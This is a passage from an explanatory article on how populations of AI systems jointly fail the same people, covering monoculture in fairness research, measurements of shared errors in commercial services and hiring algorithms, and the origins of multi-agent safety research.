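# Populations of interacting AI systems as an object of study in fairness research and multi-agent safety

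## What does it mean to study a population of AI systems rather than a single model?

A population of AI systems is the set of systems that together determine what happens to people in some setting, such as all the software that screens résumés in a labor market or all the trading programs on a stock exchange. Developers mostly test such systems one at a time, and for years most research on their harms did the same. Fairness researchers, who study whether algorithms treat people justly, now also worry that the same people may get bad outcomes from every system they encounter. Researchers in multi-agent safety, a branch of AI safety, study failures that arise when systems interact.

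*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which three companies use algorithms to decide which of the same ten excellent candidates to interview, and each company wrongly rejects two. If all three reject the same two people, those two end up without a job. If each company rejects a different pair, six people miss one chance each, but nobody is rejected by all three. Each company's error rate is 20% in both cases, so an auditor who examined the companies separately would report the same results.

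Suppose a buyer and a seller each use an AI agent, a system that acts for its user, to bargain over a used camera. The buyer will pay up to $300 and the seller will accept anything above $250, so any price in between suits both people better than no sale. But if each agent has learned to hold out for the best terms, and neither has access to the other side's limit, they can fail to reach a deal. Neither agent has malfunctioned, and each might do well in a test against a scripted opponent. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that agents faithfully serving different people can still come into conflict where those people's interests diverge.

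A more careful auditor could catch the job applicant's problem by keeping the separate test results and comparing them person by person. This would not reveal the failed camera sale, because that behavior appears only when the two agents interact.

### Basic terms

A model is a mathematical function that a developer has fitted to data. It takes an input, such as a résumé, and returns an output, such as a score. A deployed system is the model plus everything around it in use, including the cutoff score an employer picks and the staff who act on the result. One model can be part of many deployed systems, and two employers who license the same model can still reject different people if they set different cutoffs. A language model generates text, having learned from very large collections of writing to predict how a text continues.

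An AI agent pursues a task by taking actions, such as sending messages or placing orders, and the person or firm it acts for is its principal. Hammond and colleagues use "agent" only for the more autonomous and goal-directed systems, and acknowledge that the line between these and other AI systems is not always clear. They also note that software is easy to copy, so a developer can spread the cost of training one model over millions of instances. A large population of agents may therefore contain only a few distinct models.

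A model's error rate is the share of cases it gets wrong. A false positive is a wrong yes, and a false negative is a wrong no, such as rejecting a qualified candidate. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) observe in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* that which error is worse depends on the setting. When an employer screens résumés, a false positive adds a little work at the interview stage, while a false negative can end the hiring process for the candidate. When a court uses software to predict a defendant's risk, a false positive can keep someone locked up.

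Error rates don't measure how much systems' errors overlap. Judging overlap requires the idea of statistical independence. Two systems' errors are independent if knowing that one system failed a person doesn't change the probability that the other did. The probabilities of independent errors can be multiplied. If three companies each wrongly reject 20% of good candidates, and their errors are independent, the chance that all three reject a given candidate is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. In a pool of ten, that is 0.08 people on average. If all three companies reject the same two people out of ten, the overlap is far above that figure and their errors are positively correlated. If each company rejects a different pair, there is less overlap than chance would produce, since about one candidate in ten would be rejected at least twice if the companies' errors were independent. Toups and colleagues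 use independence as their null model, which is their assumption about how unconnected systems would behave, and measure excess agreement against it.

Fairness has competing definitions. Group fairness compares statistics across groups that differ in race, sex or a similar trait, and people disagree about which statistic to compare. In the dispute over COMPAS, a risk score for criminal defendants, the news organization ProPublica showed that error rates differed between groups, while the score's maker, Northpointe, defended it as equally accurate across groups. Individual fairness requires a system to treat similar people similarly. A system can meet both requirements and still belong to a set of systems that all reject the same person. If the two candidates whom all three companies reject come from different groups, the group averages won't reveal the problem. Each company may also treat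 similar candidates similarly by applying its flawed standard consistently.

Many developers borrow their group measure from US employment law. A selection rate is the share of a group's applicants whom a procedure selects. Under the four-fifths rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), federal agencies generally regard a rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. In an article on the rule's limitations, Raghavan and Kim give the example of a benefit that goes to 67% of Black applicants and 90% of white applicants. The ratio is 74%, which is below the threshold. Selbst and colleagues stress that the threshold does not settle a legal case, because the employer may still show that the test is job-related and a business necessity, and the plaintiff may answer with an equally effective alternative that discriminates less.

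The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the law against job discrimination, sent the White House a plan to rescind the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review gave November 2026 as the projected date of final action and January 2027 as the effective date, and noted that other agencies could continue to apply the guidelines. Even if the rule survives, it covers only one selection procedure at a time. A regulator who applied it to three employers in turn would not learn how many applicants all three had rejected.

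### Three routes to a joint outcome

Systems may make separate decisions about the same people. For example, three employers may use AI to screen the same applicant without communicating with one another, and each would reject the same résumés if the other two closed. Their rejections may still coincide because they share a vendor or their training data has the same gap. This is a common-cause failure, in which several systems fail together because they share a flaw, without affecting one another.

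Systems may also interact directly. In a cascading failure, a fault in one system causes failures in others, as when one agent's mistaken summary becomes the next agent's input. Interaction can also be strategic, with each agent choosing based on what it predicts the other will do, as in the camera sale. Harm can also arise when no agent is faulty and none is competing with another. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) gives a toy model in which each agent *i* can raise a metric by an amount αᵢ. Raising the metric helps while it stays below a threshold *a*, but raising it further damages the goal it was meant to represent. Every αᵢ is smaller than *a*, but their sum is larger, so the agents can together exceed the threshold without planning to, even though a test of any one agent would find no problem. Manheim calls this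 accidental steering.

Models influence each other most slowly through shared data. In a feedback loop, a model's outputs change the data that it or other models later learn from. Manheim describes an example from the writer Cathy O'Neil in which a model predicts more crime in areas with many minority residents, so police patrol those areas more heavily and find more crime there. The new records are used in the next round of training and reinforce an assumption that was never justified. When several models learn from the same records, one model's output can affect what another learns even if the two never interact directly.

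Common-cause and cascading failures are easy to confuse because they can leave identical traces. If three employers' screening programs reject the same applicant, all three may have learned from data with too few examples of people who had taken career breaks (a common cause), or the first may have rejected her by mistake and entered a warning in a database that the other two consult (a cascade). Repairing the first program and running the applications again would distinguish the two. In a cascade, the applicant would regain her chances at all three employers, but with a common cause she would regain them only at the first. Buying from different vendors may help against a shared flaw, but it does little against a bad entry that every vendor's product reads.

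Most questions in the two fields concern one of these routes. Researchers who study separate decisions ask whether the same people fail everywhere, whether a shared vendor is to blame, and whether different language models make the same mistakes. Those who study direct interaction look at bargaining, collusion and the spread of errors among agents. Those who study shared data ask what happens to models that learn from other models' output.

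### How the two fields came to look beyond the single model

Selbst and colleagues wrote in 2019 that most fairness papers drew a boundary around a model, its inputs and its outputs, then looked for a mathematical property of that system that could count as fairness. They called this a category error because, in their view, fairness belongs to employment or criminal justice as a whole, and the software is only a part. They named five traps that come from abstracting away the social setting, two of which matter most for populations.

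The framing trap is the failure to model the entire system over which a fairness criterion should hold. One example is a tool that rates the risk of defendants awaiting trial. Its developer may guarantee that racial disparity will stay below some limit if the court uses certain thresholds for low, medium and high risk. But a judge makes the final decision. If she follows the tool's recommendations only some of the time, the effective thresholds shift and the guarantee weakens. If she departs from them more readily in some types of case than in others, the guarantee may be worthless.

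The ripple-effect trap is the failure to understand how a new technology changes the behavior and values of the setting it enters. Judges may defer to a score because it looks rigorous, or resist it because a private company produced it. Over time, a court may prioritize a defendant's dangerousness over other grounds for punishment simply because it is expressed as a number. Defendants also react to being scored. For example, the COMPAS questionnaire asked how many of a person's friends had been arrested, and someone might lie to get a lower risk score.

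This critique extended the analysis to judges, managers and institutions, but not to other algorithms that might be used to judge the same person. Those were added by work on algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms (the opposite is polyculture). Kleinberg and Raghavan wrote about shared algorithms in 2021. A year later, Bommasani and colleagues studied decision-makers who build their systems from shared components, and Creel and Hellman also wrote about the uniform outcomes that can result. Toups, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues then proposed ecosystem-level analysis, which examines the combined outcomes people receive from all the systems deployed in a setting. It starts from a table of which system failed which person.

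Safety researchers came to populations from a different problem. They already had a long list of cases in which a single system satisfied the letter of its objective but defeated the purpose, and Manheim asked what the equivalent would be with several systems. Manheim defines a multi-agent failure as one in which an agent that can do well in some circumstances behaves in a way that harms its own results because of what other agents do. No agent needs to act maliciously. Manheim's example is poker, where a player has to estimate the cards and also model opponents who are modeling the player, and the difficulty grows quickly with each added player. Manheim excluded systems that absorb bias from their training data or make no attempt at fairness, calling these important but "more basic failures of system design". The policing loop therefore appears in a founding paper of multi-agent safety,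 but as a complication outside the paper's classification.

*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) set out a research agenda for preventing catastrophic failures of cooperation among AI systems powerful enough to change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Clifton drew on game theory and on research into why rational parties go to war when a settlement would spare both the losses of fighting. Two explanations seemed most plausible. The parties may be unable to credibly promise to honor a settlement, or each may have private information about its strength and a reason to misrepresent it. AI might alter both conditions, since software agents may be able to inspect one another's workings or modify themselves in ways that bind them to an agreement.

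In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, a report concerned with human extinction, Critch and Krueger (2020) classified cases by how many people delegate a task and how many AI systems receive it, from one of each (single/single) to several of each (multi/multi). They found that technical safety research had dealt mainly with single/single. Their "multiplicity thesis" holds that this case will not last. Once one person can delegate effectively to one powerful system, other people will have reason to seek a share of control, its makers to sell copies, and rival laboratories to reproduce it. Critch and Krueger acknowledged that people might manage the result by ordinary agreement, as governments did when they banned the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. But they cited the stock market "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, which arose from the trading algorithms of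 competing firms, as a reason for doubt, and concluded that technical work on cases beyond single/single should begin before anyone needs it.

By the end of 2020, the subject had a name, cooperative AI. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) argued that AI research had concentrated on the intelligence of individual agents and should now study social intelligence, the ability of groups to cooperate on the problems they face. Their examples ranged from self-driving cars negotiating a lane change to states preparing for a pandemic. They listed fairness, safety, interpretability and robustness as established aims of AI research and proposed adding cooperation as a separate aim. They also warned that groups can use their skill at cooperating to exclude or coerce outsiders.

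Hammond and colleagues cite all four works as forerunners of their 2025 report, published by the Cooperative AI Foundation. They object that developers still build and test AI systems in isolation, although the systems will soon interact. Unlike the earlier agendas, their report also covers cooperation that nobody outside the group wants, such as price-fixing, and it sorts failures by the agents' incentives. It excludes any risk that could arise in essentially the same way with a single system.

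## How often is the same person failed by every system?

The table from which Toups and colleagues start, which they call a failure matrix, has one row per person and one column per system. A cell contains 1 if the system got that person wrong and 0 if it got them right. If yᵢ is the correct answer for person *i* and ŷᵢⱼ is the answer system *j* gave, then

F[i, j] = 1 if ŷᵢⱼ ≠ yᵢ, and 0 otherwise.

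The three companies choosing among ten excellent candidates produce different matrices depending on whether they wrongly reject the same pair or different pairs:

| Candidates | Same pair rejected (companies A, B, C) | Different pairs rejected (companies A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 3 and 4 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 5 and 6 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| 7 to 10 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

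In both cases, each company's column averages 0.2, which is its false negative rate. A candidate suffers systemic failure when their row is all 1s. This happens to candidates 1 and 2 in the first case and to nobody in the second. Toups and colleagues single out these rows because getting one acceptance instead of none usually matters far more to a person than getting two instead of one.

### Comparing the count with chance

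Inaccurate systems will sometimes fail the same person by coincidence, so a raw count of such rows mostly reflects how inaccurate the systems are. To correct for this, Toups and colleagues first compute each system's failure rate, which is the average of its column over all N people:

fⱼ = (1/N) × Σᵢ F[i, j].

They then count the failures in each row and find the share of people with exactly *t* of them:

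P_observed(t) = (number of rows with exactly t failures) / N.

The comparison figure comes from the Poisson-binomial distribution, which describes how many heads to expect from several coins that each have a different bias. Here the coins are the *k* systems and their biases are the failure rates. The calculation takes every set A of *t* systems that could be the ones to fail, multiplies the probabilities for that set, and adds the results:

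P_baseline(t) = Σ over A of [∏ fⱼ for j in A] × [∏ (1 − fⱼ) for j not in A].

For systemic failure, *t* equals *k* and there is only one such set, so the formula reduces to f₁ × f₂ × … × fₖ.

Speech recognition services from Microsoft, IBM and Google had error rates of 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2% on DIGIT, a set of about 2,000 recordings of spoken digits. If their errors were independent, all three would fail on 2.7% of the recordings, or about 53. All three actually failed on 12.9%, or about 258.

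The same numbers show that a user might gain little by switching. Microsoft's service was the most accurate, but both of the others also failed on 59% of the recordings it got wrong. If the services failed independently, that share would be 12%. When Google's service got a recording wrong, both of the others also failed 27% of the time. Toups and colleagues found this pattern across their data and call it "leader following", meaning that a failure by the best system is a stronger sign that every system will fail than a failure by the worst.

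### Commercial systems from 2020 to 2022

DIGIT is one of eleven datasets in the study. The predictions come from HAPI, an audit in which Chen and colleagues sent the same test material to commercial services every year from 2020 to 2022. The nine services were split evenly among three tasks: recognizing spoken commands, naming the emotion on a face, and judging whether text is positive or negative. Google had a service for all three tasks, Microsoft for two, and Amazon, IBM, Baidu and Face++ for one each.

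In every dataset, all three services failed together and succeeded together more often than would be expected if their errors were independent. Mixed results were mostly rarer than expected. Toups and colleagues call this pattern homogeneous outcomes. Multiplying their published error rates gives the predictions below.

| Dataset | Task | Error rates | Systemic failure if independent | Systemic failure observed |
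|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIGIT | speech | 0.217, 0.259, 0.472 | 2.7% | 12.9% |
| RAFDB | facial emotion | 0.283, 0.343, 0.388 | 3.8% | 15.2% |
| IMDB | sentiment | 0.136, 0.219, 0.484 | 1.4% | 4.3% |
| WAIMAI | sentiment | 0.110, 0.151, 0.181 | 0.3% | 6.5% |
| FLUENT | speech | 0.019, 0.025, 0.081 | 0.004% | 1.0% |

The difference between the observed and predicted rates of systemic failure can rank datasets differently from the ratio of the two. In FLUENT, the observed rate is only one percentage point above the predicted rate but more than 200 times as high. In RAFDB, it is over eleven points above the predicted rate and four times as high. For a person choosing among products, the difference is probably more useful, because it shows how many more people than predicted are failed by every system. The ratio becomes very large when the systems are accurate, even if very few people are affected.

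The rows here are recordings, images and reviews, and one speaker can supply many recordings. A rate of 12.9% is therefore a share of recordings, not of speakers. It could mean that every speaker had a few recordings that every system failed on, or that a few speakers had almost all of their recordings fail this way, which would be a very different harm.

The overlap may arise partly because some cases are harder than others. Suppose three systems each fail 20% of cases overall, but a quarter of the cases are hard and each system fails 60% of those. Each must then fail about 6.7% of the rest. Even if the systems fail independently within each group, all three will fail on about 5.4% of cases, compared with 0.8% if every case were equally hard. Toups and colleagues fitted a model of this kind, in which every system's error rate rises by the same factor on hard cases. The model best matched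 the observed patterns when roughly a quarter of cases were about three and a half times as error-prone as average, which they consider quite extreme.

Toups and colleagues also looked for direct evidence of difficulty in FER+, a dataset of face images in which ten people labeled the emotion in each image. Systemic failures were more common where the labelers disagreed, but they exceeded the baseline even where all or nearly all the labelers agreed. Ambiguity to humans therefore explains some of the overlap but leaves a good deal unexplained. Toups and colleagues chose not to build difficulty into their main baseline because what is hard for a model may be easy for a person, and because someone whom every system fails bears the same consequences whether or not the case was difficult. Other researchers dispute their choice of baseline, and Jo (2026) argues in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*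 that no measurement of excess agreement can avoid choosing one.

### Where improvements went

Toups and colleagues found that when a vendor improved its service, the improvement was less likely to help people whom every service had failed than people whom only some had failed. They examined each case in which a service's accuracy rose by at least half a percentage point from one year to the next, and checked which of its first-year errors it had corrected by the second. On average, both other services had also failed on 27% of the first-year errors, but on only about 10% of the errors that were corrected.

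Amazon's sentiment service cut its error rate on WAIMAI, a set of Chinese food-delivery reviews, by 2.5 percentage points between 2020 and 2021, a net gain of 303 correctly classified reviews. This did not reduce systemic failure, the number of reviews that Amazon, Baidu and Google all misjudged. Amazon corrected 78 reviews that the other two also misjudged, but it newly misjudged 78 others that both already got wrong. Nearly two-thirds of its corrections were on reviews that both competitors already judged correctly, although such reviews had made up only about a third of its errors.

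A case that all three services get wrong is probably harder than one that only Amazon gets wrong, so it is unsurprising that such cases improve somewhat less. The gap still matters to anyone who tracks progress by accuracy, because a vendor could report a real improvement every year while the number of people without a working option stayed the same. When services got worse, their new errors fell disproportionately on cases the others already got wrong.

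These results describe products that are now at least four years old. Toups and colleagues could not test whether shared data or components caused the overlap, because the vendors had disclosed too little about how they built the products.

### Skin tone and shared errors

The dermatology part of the study has the clearest link to fairness. It used 656 photographs of skin lesions that biopsies had shown to be malignant or benign. Two prominent models, ModelDerm and DeepDerm, and two board-certified dermatologists had classified the photographs. A systemic failure for the models means that both misclassified the same photograph, and the same definition applies to the dermatologists.

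Both pairs erred together more often than they would have if their errors were independent, and the dermatologists did so more than the models. Toups and colleagues also separated the images by skin tone. The models' rate of joint failure was 8.2 percentage points above the rate expected from independent errors on the darkest skin and 1.5 points below it on the lightest, so a second model was a poorer check on the first for dark-skinned patients. The dermatologists' excess did not vary significantly with skin tone, and a second dermatologist was a weak check on the first for all patients.

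Earlier work on the same photographs had found that both the models and the dermatologists were less accurate on dark skin. The new disparity is separate from that one, because Toups and colleagues computed each group's baseline from that group's error rates. Suppose two models each misdiagnose 30 out of 100 patients in each of two groups. An audit of either model would find no disparity. But the models might misdiagnose the same 30 patients in one group and 60 different patients in the other, so 30 patients in the first group and none in the second would be misdiagnosed twice.

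The finding is based on two models, two doctors and a few hundred photographs. Toups and colleagues left out a third model, which labeled almost everything benign, and the disparity grew when they included it. It is an open question whether the disparity exists in the dermatology products that clinics use today.

### Measurements of newer systems

A recent study of medical chatbots comes close to repeating the exercise. Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, gave 32 real patient cases, most of them orthopedic and nearly all with medical images, to seven AI products through the interfaces the public uses. The products included ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Microsoft Copilot. A surgeon graded every answer against what had happened to the patient, and a panel of nineteen physicians reviewed the grades.

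All seven products failed on the same 11 of the 32 cases, or 34%. If their failures were independent, multiplying their individual failure rates, which ranged from 75% to 84%, would predict 19%, or about six cases. The products also tended to fail in the same way. On nine of the eleven multiple-choice cases, most of them picked the same wrong option, and on one hip X-ray all seven missed the same second fracture. A failure matrix records whether each system was wrong, but not whether two systems gave the same wrong answer. This matters to a patient because two conflicting answers at least give them a reason to see a doctor.

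The 34% is weak evidence about ordinary patients, because the physicians picked cases they expected AI to get wrong. The sample is also small, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 20% to 52%, and its lower end is only just above the 19% expected if the products failed independently. Six of the scenarios appear twice, once as a multiple-choice question and once as an open one. When each scenario is counted once, all seven products failed every version of 8 out of 26.

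Some of the HAPI results came from speech recognition, for which *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) provides a newer comparison of eleven systems on the same audio. Some systems left out many whispered words that others picked up, so a person who dictates in a whisper could solve the problem by switching products. Switching would not fix some of the errors on Saudi and Emirati Arabic, because every system made them. This result concerns dialects rather than individual speakers, but a buyer comparing average error rates would not notice such a gap.

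Other studies collect the data needed to count the people failed by every system but report different measures. In May 2026, *Radiology* published a comparison by Maiter and colleagues of seven commercial devices for detecting lung cancer on chest X-rays. According to AuntMinnie's *AI devices vary widely in lung cancer detection*, the researchers ran all seven on X-rays from the same 5,235 patients, and the devices detected between 20.8% and 77.8% of the visible cancers. Agreement among the devices was low, at 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

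The low agreement score doesn't show how often all seven devices missed the same cancer. Only 1.4% of the patients had a visible tumor, so the score depends mainly on how the devices treated the other patients, and their false alarm rates varied widely. Seven devices could disagree about thousands of healthy lungs and still overlook the same tumors. The best device missed about 22% of the visible cancers, so the share missed by all seven could be anything up to that figure. *Commercial AI Varies in Lung Cancer Detection* explains that the researchers had confirmed diagnoses from hospital records. They could therefore find the exact share by counting the visible cancers that every device missed.

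### What the method assumes

The calculation needs a correct label for every case, and labels are often least reliable where all the systems fail. Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, tested three products that detect bleeding in the brain on 3,902 scans from a Swedish hospital. If two radiologists and all three products had called a scan negative, as happened with 3,517 scans, the researchers counted it as truly negative without checking it again. A bleed that everyone missed would therefore be recorded as a healthy patient whom both radiologists and all three products had classified correctly. This could happen, because both radiologists had missed eight of the 176 confirmed bleeds, which were found only when a product flagged them. *Lung nodule detection and potential impact on guideline-based management*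 acknowledges the same gap in its comparison of three commercial tools, since without an independent reading of every scan it could not count the nodules that all three had missed.

A faulty test can also make systems look worse than they are. In *FinExam-10K* (2026), 17 language models all failed the same 188 finance exam questions, but 141 of those questions lacked part of their context, so many of the shared failures may reflect the questions rather than the models. Hiring decisions often have no correct label, so researchers count rejections instead. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) found that, among applicants assessed by a single vendor, more were rejected everywhere they applied than would be expected if the decisions were independent.

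The method also assumes that the researcher knows which systems a person could use. Adding a system to the matrix can only lower the systemic failure rate or leave it unchanged, because a person counts as failed only if every system fails them. *FinGREAT* (2026) reports that when 44 models classified 483 financial passages, all of them got only two passages wrong. Yet two equally accurate leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6-Astra, made 35 errors each and shared 27 of them, where independence would predict two or three. For a customer who can choose only between those two, the systemic failure rate is much higher than the figure for all 44 suggests. Likewise, an auditor who includes every employer in the country will understate how often job applicants are rejected by every employer within their reach.

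Finally, the systems must not affect one another. Chen and colleagues sent each service the same file, and no service received another's answer. But an employer may see that an applicant has been out of work since the last rejection, and a doctor may read an earlier AI report before ordering a second one. In such cases, the failure matrix would still correctly show which people every system had failed, but the gap between the observed rate and the baseline would mix common-cause failures with cascading ones.

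## Does sharing a vendor or a component lead to the same people being rejected?

The overlap that Toups and colleagues found among commercial systems may arise because the systems share components. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) proposed the component-sharing hypothesis, that systemic failures increase when deployed systems share components such as training data or an underlying model. They tested it by building systems themselves and controlling what went into them.

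They measured outcome homogenization with a ratio:

H = (share of people whom every system fails) / (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₖ).

H is 1 when the systems fail the same people as often as they would if their failures were independent, and above 1 when they do so more often. Suppose two systems each fail two people out of four. If they fail the same two, H is 0.5 / (0.5 × 0.5), or 2. If they fail no one in common, H is 0. A second version uses the failure rates of groups, such as racial groups, instead of individual outcomes.

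### Experiments with shared data and shared models

The data-sharing experiments used US census records, German credit contracts and the records of American law students. Bommasani and colleagues trained two or three models on each dataset to predict different facts about the same person. For the census records, one model predicted whether a person had a job, another their income relative to the poverty line, and a third whether they had health insurance. The researchers trained the models either on one shared sample of people or each on its own sample of the same size from the same population.

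The models that shared a sample made about as many errors as those with separate samples, but they generally failed the same people more often. In some runs, though, separate samples produced as much overlap or more. The gap also narrowed as the samples grew, which makes sense because two large samples from one population contain much the same information.

On the census records, the overlap was also clearer for individuals than for racial groups, for which H stayed near 1. Because the overlap was concentrated on particular people, a researcher comparing racial groups would have missed most of it.

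The results for shared models were mixed. A foundation model is a large model that a developer trains on broad data and others adapt to particular tasks. Bommasani and colleagues used CLIP, a foundation model for images, to build systems that detect earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities. They either left CLIP unchanged and trained a simple classifier on its output, or retrained all of CLIP for each task. For comparison, they trained models from scratch on the celebrity photographs alone. The models trained from scratch had the most overlap, although the hypothesis predicted they would have the least because they shared no foundation model. Bommasani and colleagues suspect that these models learned quirks of the celebrity photographs, and that CLIP's broader training kept the other systems from doing so. Of the two methods that used CLIP, leaving it unchanged produced more overlap,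 as predicted.

They also adapted RoBERTa, a language model, to four text-classification tasks. Leaving it unchanged again produced the most overlap. But a method that altered less than 0.1% of its parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, produced about as much overlap as one that altered all of them. The share of parameters two systems have in common is therefore a poor guide to how often they fail together. Because the four tasks used unrelated texts, overlap could be measured only for groups of texts, sorted by whether they mentioned women or men, and not for individuals.

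None of these experiments had several systems make the same kind of decision about one person, as employers do. Failing to detect a person's earrings and necklace is not equivalent to rejecting that person for two jobs. The experiments do show that shared training data can increase overlap in failures without changing accuracy. They also suggest that knowing two products use the same foundation model does not let a buyer predict how often both will fail the same person.

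### One set of games for many employers

Four of the five researchers later studied real hiring decisions for *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*. Their data came from pymetrics, a vendor that screens applicants with online games. It covers 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. About half the employers had annual revenues above $5 billion. The vendor supplied the data voluntarily, under an agreement that gave it no veto over the findings.

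An applicant plays 12 or 16 short games meant to measure traits such as risk tolerance, processing speed and altruism. The software converts the applicant's play into numerical features. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the features of at least 50 current employees in the role from those of random profiles in its database. The model scores each applicant between 0 and 1. A score above 0.5 becomes "recommend" and a score below it becomes "do not recommend". On average, 41.8% of applications fell below the cutoff.

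Twelve of the games are the same for every position, and pymetrics reuses a person's results for 330 days. Someone who applies to a bank in March and a manufacturer in June therefore plays them only once. The two companies' models may weight each feature differently, but both use the March record, which is a common cause of their decisions in the strict sense. If the applicant was ill that day, the illness can count against her twice, although neither company knows of the other's decision.

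Some employers share the model as well as the games. In the data, 42 models screened applicants for more than one company. Such a model gives an applicant with one stored record the same score at each company, so rejection by one means rejection by the others. Few people in the data applied to two companies that shared a model, so shared models explain little of the overall pattern.

A recommendation is only the first stage of hiring, and the data don't show whom the employers interviewed or hired. The researchers treat "do not recommend" as a rejection because each position drew 2,404 applications on average, too many for recruiters to read. This assumption is reasonable for large employers but may not hold everywhere. In earlier work they cite, recruiters with fewer applications shortlisted between 18% and 31% of the people an algorithm had ranked in the bottom half. Some pymetrics clients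 also saw finer grades than yes or no.

### Racial disparities that disappear in the average

With all positions pooled, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants. The first rate is 90% of the second, which passes the four-fifths rule. The vendor's researchers had earlier pooled their data the same way and found no disparity that would prompt legal scrutiny.

US guidelines apply the rule to each job, so *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* tests each position separately. A position counts as showing adverse impact if it fails the rule and the difference between the groups is statistically significant. The researchers tested only positions where at least 30 applicants reported their race, and they corrected for the false alarms expected from running hundreds of tests.

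| Group | Recommendation rate, all positions pooled | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications that went to those positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 82 (10.62%) | 25.87% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 47 (5.32%) | 14.74% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 6 (0.80%) | 1.56% |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 4 (0.46%) | 0.82% |

Without the correction, the number of positions with adverse impact against Black applicants rises from 82 to 136. The last column is higher than the one before it because the affected positions attracted many applications. If Black and Asian applicants to those positions had been recommended at the same rate as the most-favored group, about 11,500 more applications from Black applicants and 29,300 more from Asian applicants would have gone forward.

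Averages can hide such disparities through cancellation or dilution. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary by the researchers, gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but seldom for finance jobs, so that the two patterns cancel out. As an example of dilution, suppose a tool screens equal numbers of applicants for each of ten positions and recommends 58% of white applicants for each. It recommends 55% of Black applicants for nine of the positions and 35% for the tenth. The tenth position's ratio is 0.60, far below the threshold, but the pooled ratio is 0.91. Dilution probably matters more in the pymetrics data, because complete cancellation would tend to require positions with adverse impact against white applicants, and very few showed it.

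The disparities arose even though the models received no names or résumés and pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model. In *Q&A* (Smith, 2026), an interview with the researchers, Sarah Bana guesses that behavior in the games acts as a proxy for race. Bana adds that the models learn from each firm's current employees, who may not be diverse, but stresses that the paper has no causal evidence. *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Harver, which owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment.

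Only about 40% of applicants reported their race. The researchers had to leave out positions where too few applicants did, so they expect that they undercounted the affected positions and people. But if people who report their race differ from those who don't, the percentages could be wrong in either direction. Many applicants also lived in other countries, where the US four-fifths rule has no legal force.

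The racial findings don't show whether sharing a vendor does harm. Each ratio depends only on who applied for that position, so an employer with its own private software could produce the same figure. The researchers also didn't observe what the same employers would have done without the games, so the data cannot support Stanford HAI's statement that the tools increase racial bias. Sharing a vendor does mean that a flaw affects more applicants, since one company's choice of games and training method affected applicants to 156 employers.

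### Rejection from every position

To study overlap, the researchers grouped people by how many positions they had applied for and counted those the models recommended for none. This happened to 10% of people with four applications and 4% of people with ten. The researchers calculated a baseline as before, assuming that each position a person chose rejected applicants independently at its own rate. As a rough illustration, if every position independently rejected 41.8% of applicants, about 3% of people would be rejected from all four positions and fewer than 0.1% from all ten. The observed rate exceeded the baseline for every number of applications, and chance is not a plausible explanation (p < 0.001).

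The figure for ten applications, which has drawn attention, represents only about 21 people, or 4% of the 522 who applied for exactly ten positions. The figure for four applications has a firmer basis, with about 3,600 systemic rejections among 35,712 people. Most applicants (84%) applied for only one pymetrics position, so they could not be rejected repeatedly in these data.

These rates also count each position separately, even when several belong to one employer. The 1,746 positions used only 555 models, so a person who applied for two jobs at the same firm could receive the same score from the same model. Being rejected twice by one firm for similar jobs is less worrying than being rejected by two firms, but the published rates combine both cases, so they probably overstate how closely separate employers' decisions agree.

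People might also fail everywhere because they apply for unsuitable jobs. The researchers could examine this because a stored model can evaluate people who never applied. They drew 1,000 applicants at random and asked pymetrics to run them through 495 models, which yielded usable results for 939 applicants. No one failed every model, and even the least successful applicant was recommended by 52 of them (11%).

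But no one applies for every job, so the researchers simulated a broader but still plausible search. They linked two models if at least one real person had applied through both, then assigned each applicant every model linked to one they had faced. This raised the average number of models per applicant from 1.23 to 145. They then drew random sets of models from each applicant's list and measured how often every model in a set rejected the applicant. That rate first fell below 0.1% with sets of 25 models, whereas sets of 10 would have been enough if the models' decisions had been independent.

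The number 25 is approximate because 0.1% of 939 applicants is less than one person, so the result depends on a few unlucky people. Only 19 of the 3.37 million people in the data applied for 20 or more pymetrics positions. The simulation rules out a universal blacklist, at least in this sample, but a person with an unfavorable record might have to apply for far more positions than almost anyone did to get a recommendation, which would only put the application in front of a recruiter.

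### A shared vendor or shared traits?

Excess overlap could come from the vendor or from the applicants, some of whom may be less attractive to every employer. To see whether overlap is normal in hiring, the researchers used an experiment from *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, by Kline, Rose and Walters. Between October 2019 and April 2021, Kline and colleagues sent about 83,000 applications from fictitious people to entry-level jobs at 108 large companies, and recorded whether an employer tried to contact the applicant. About 24% of the applications drew a response within 30 days.

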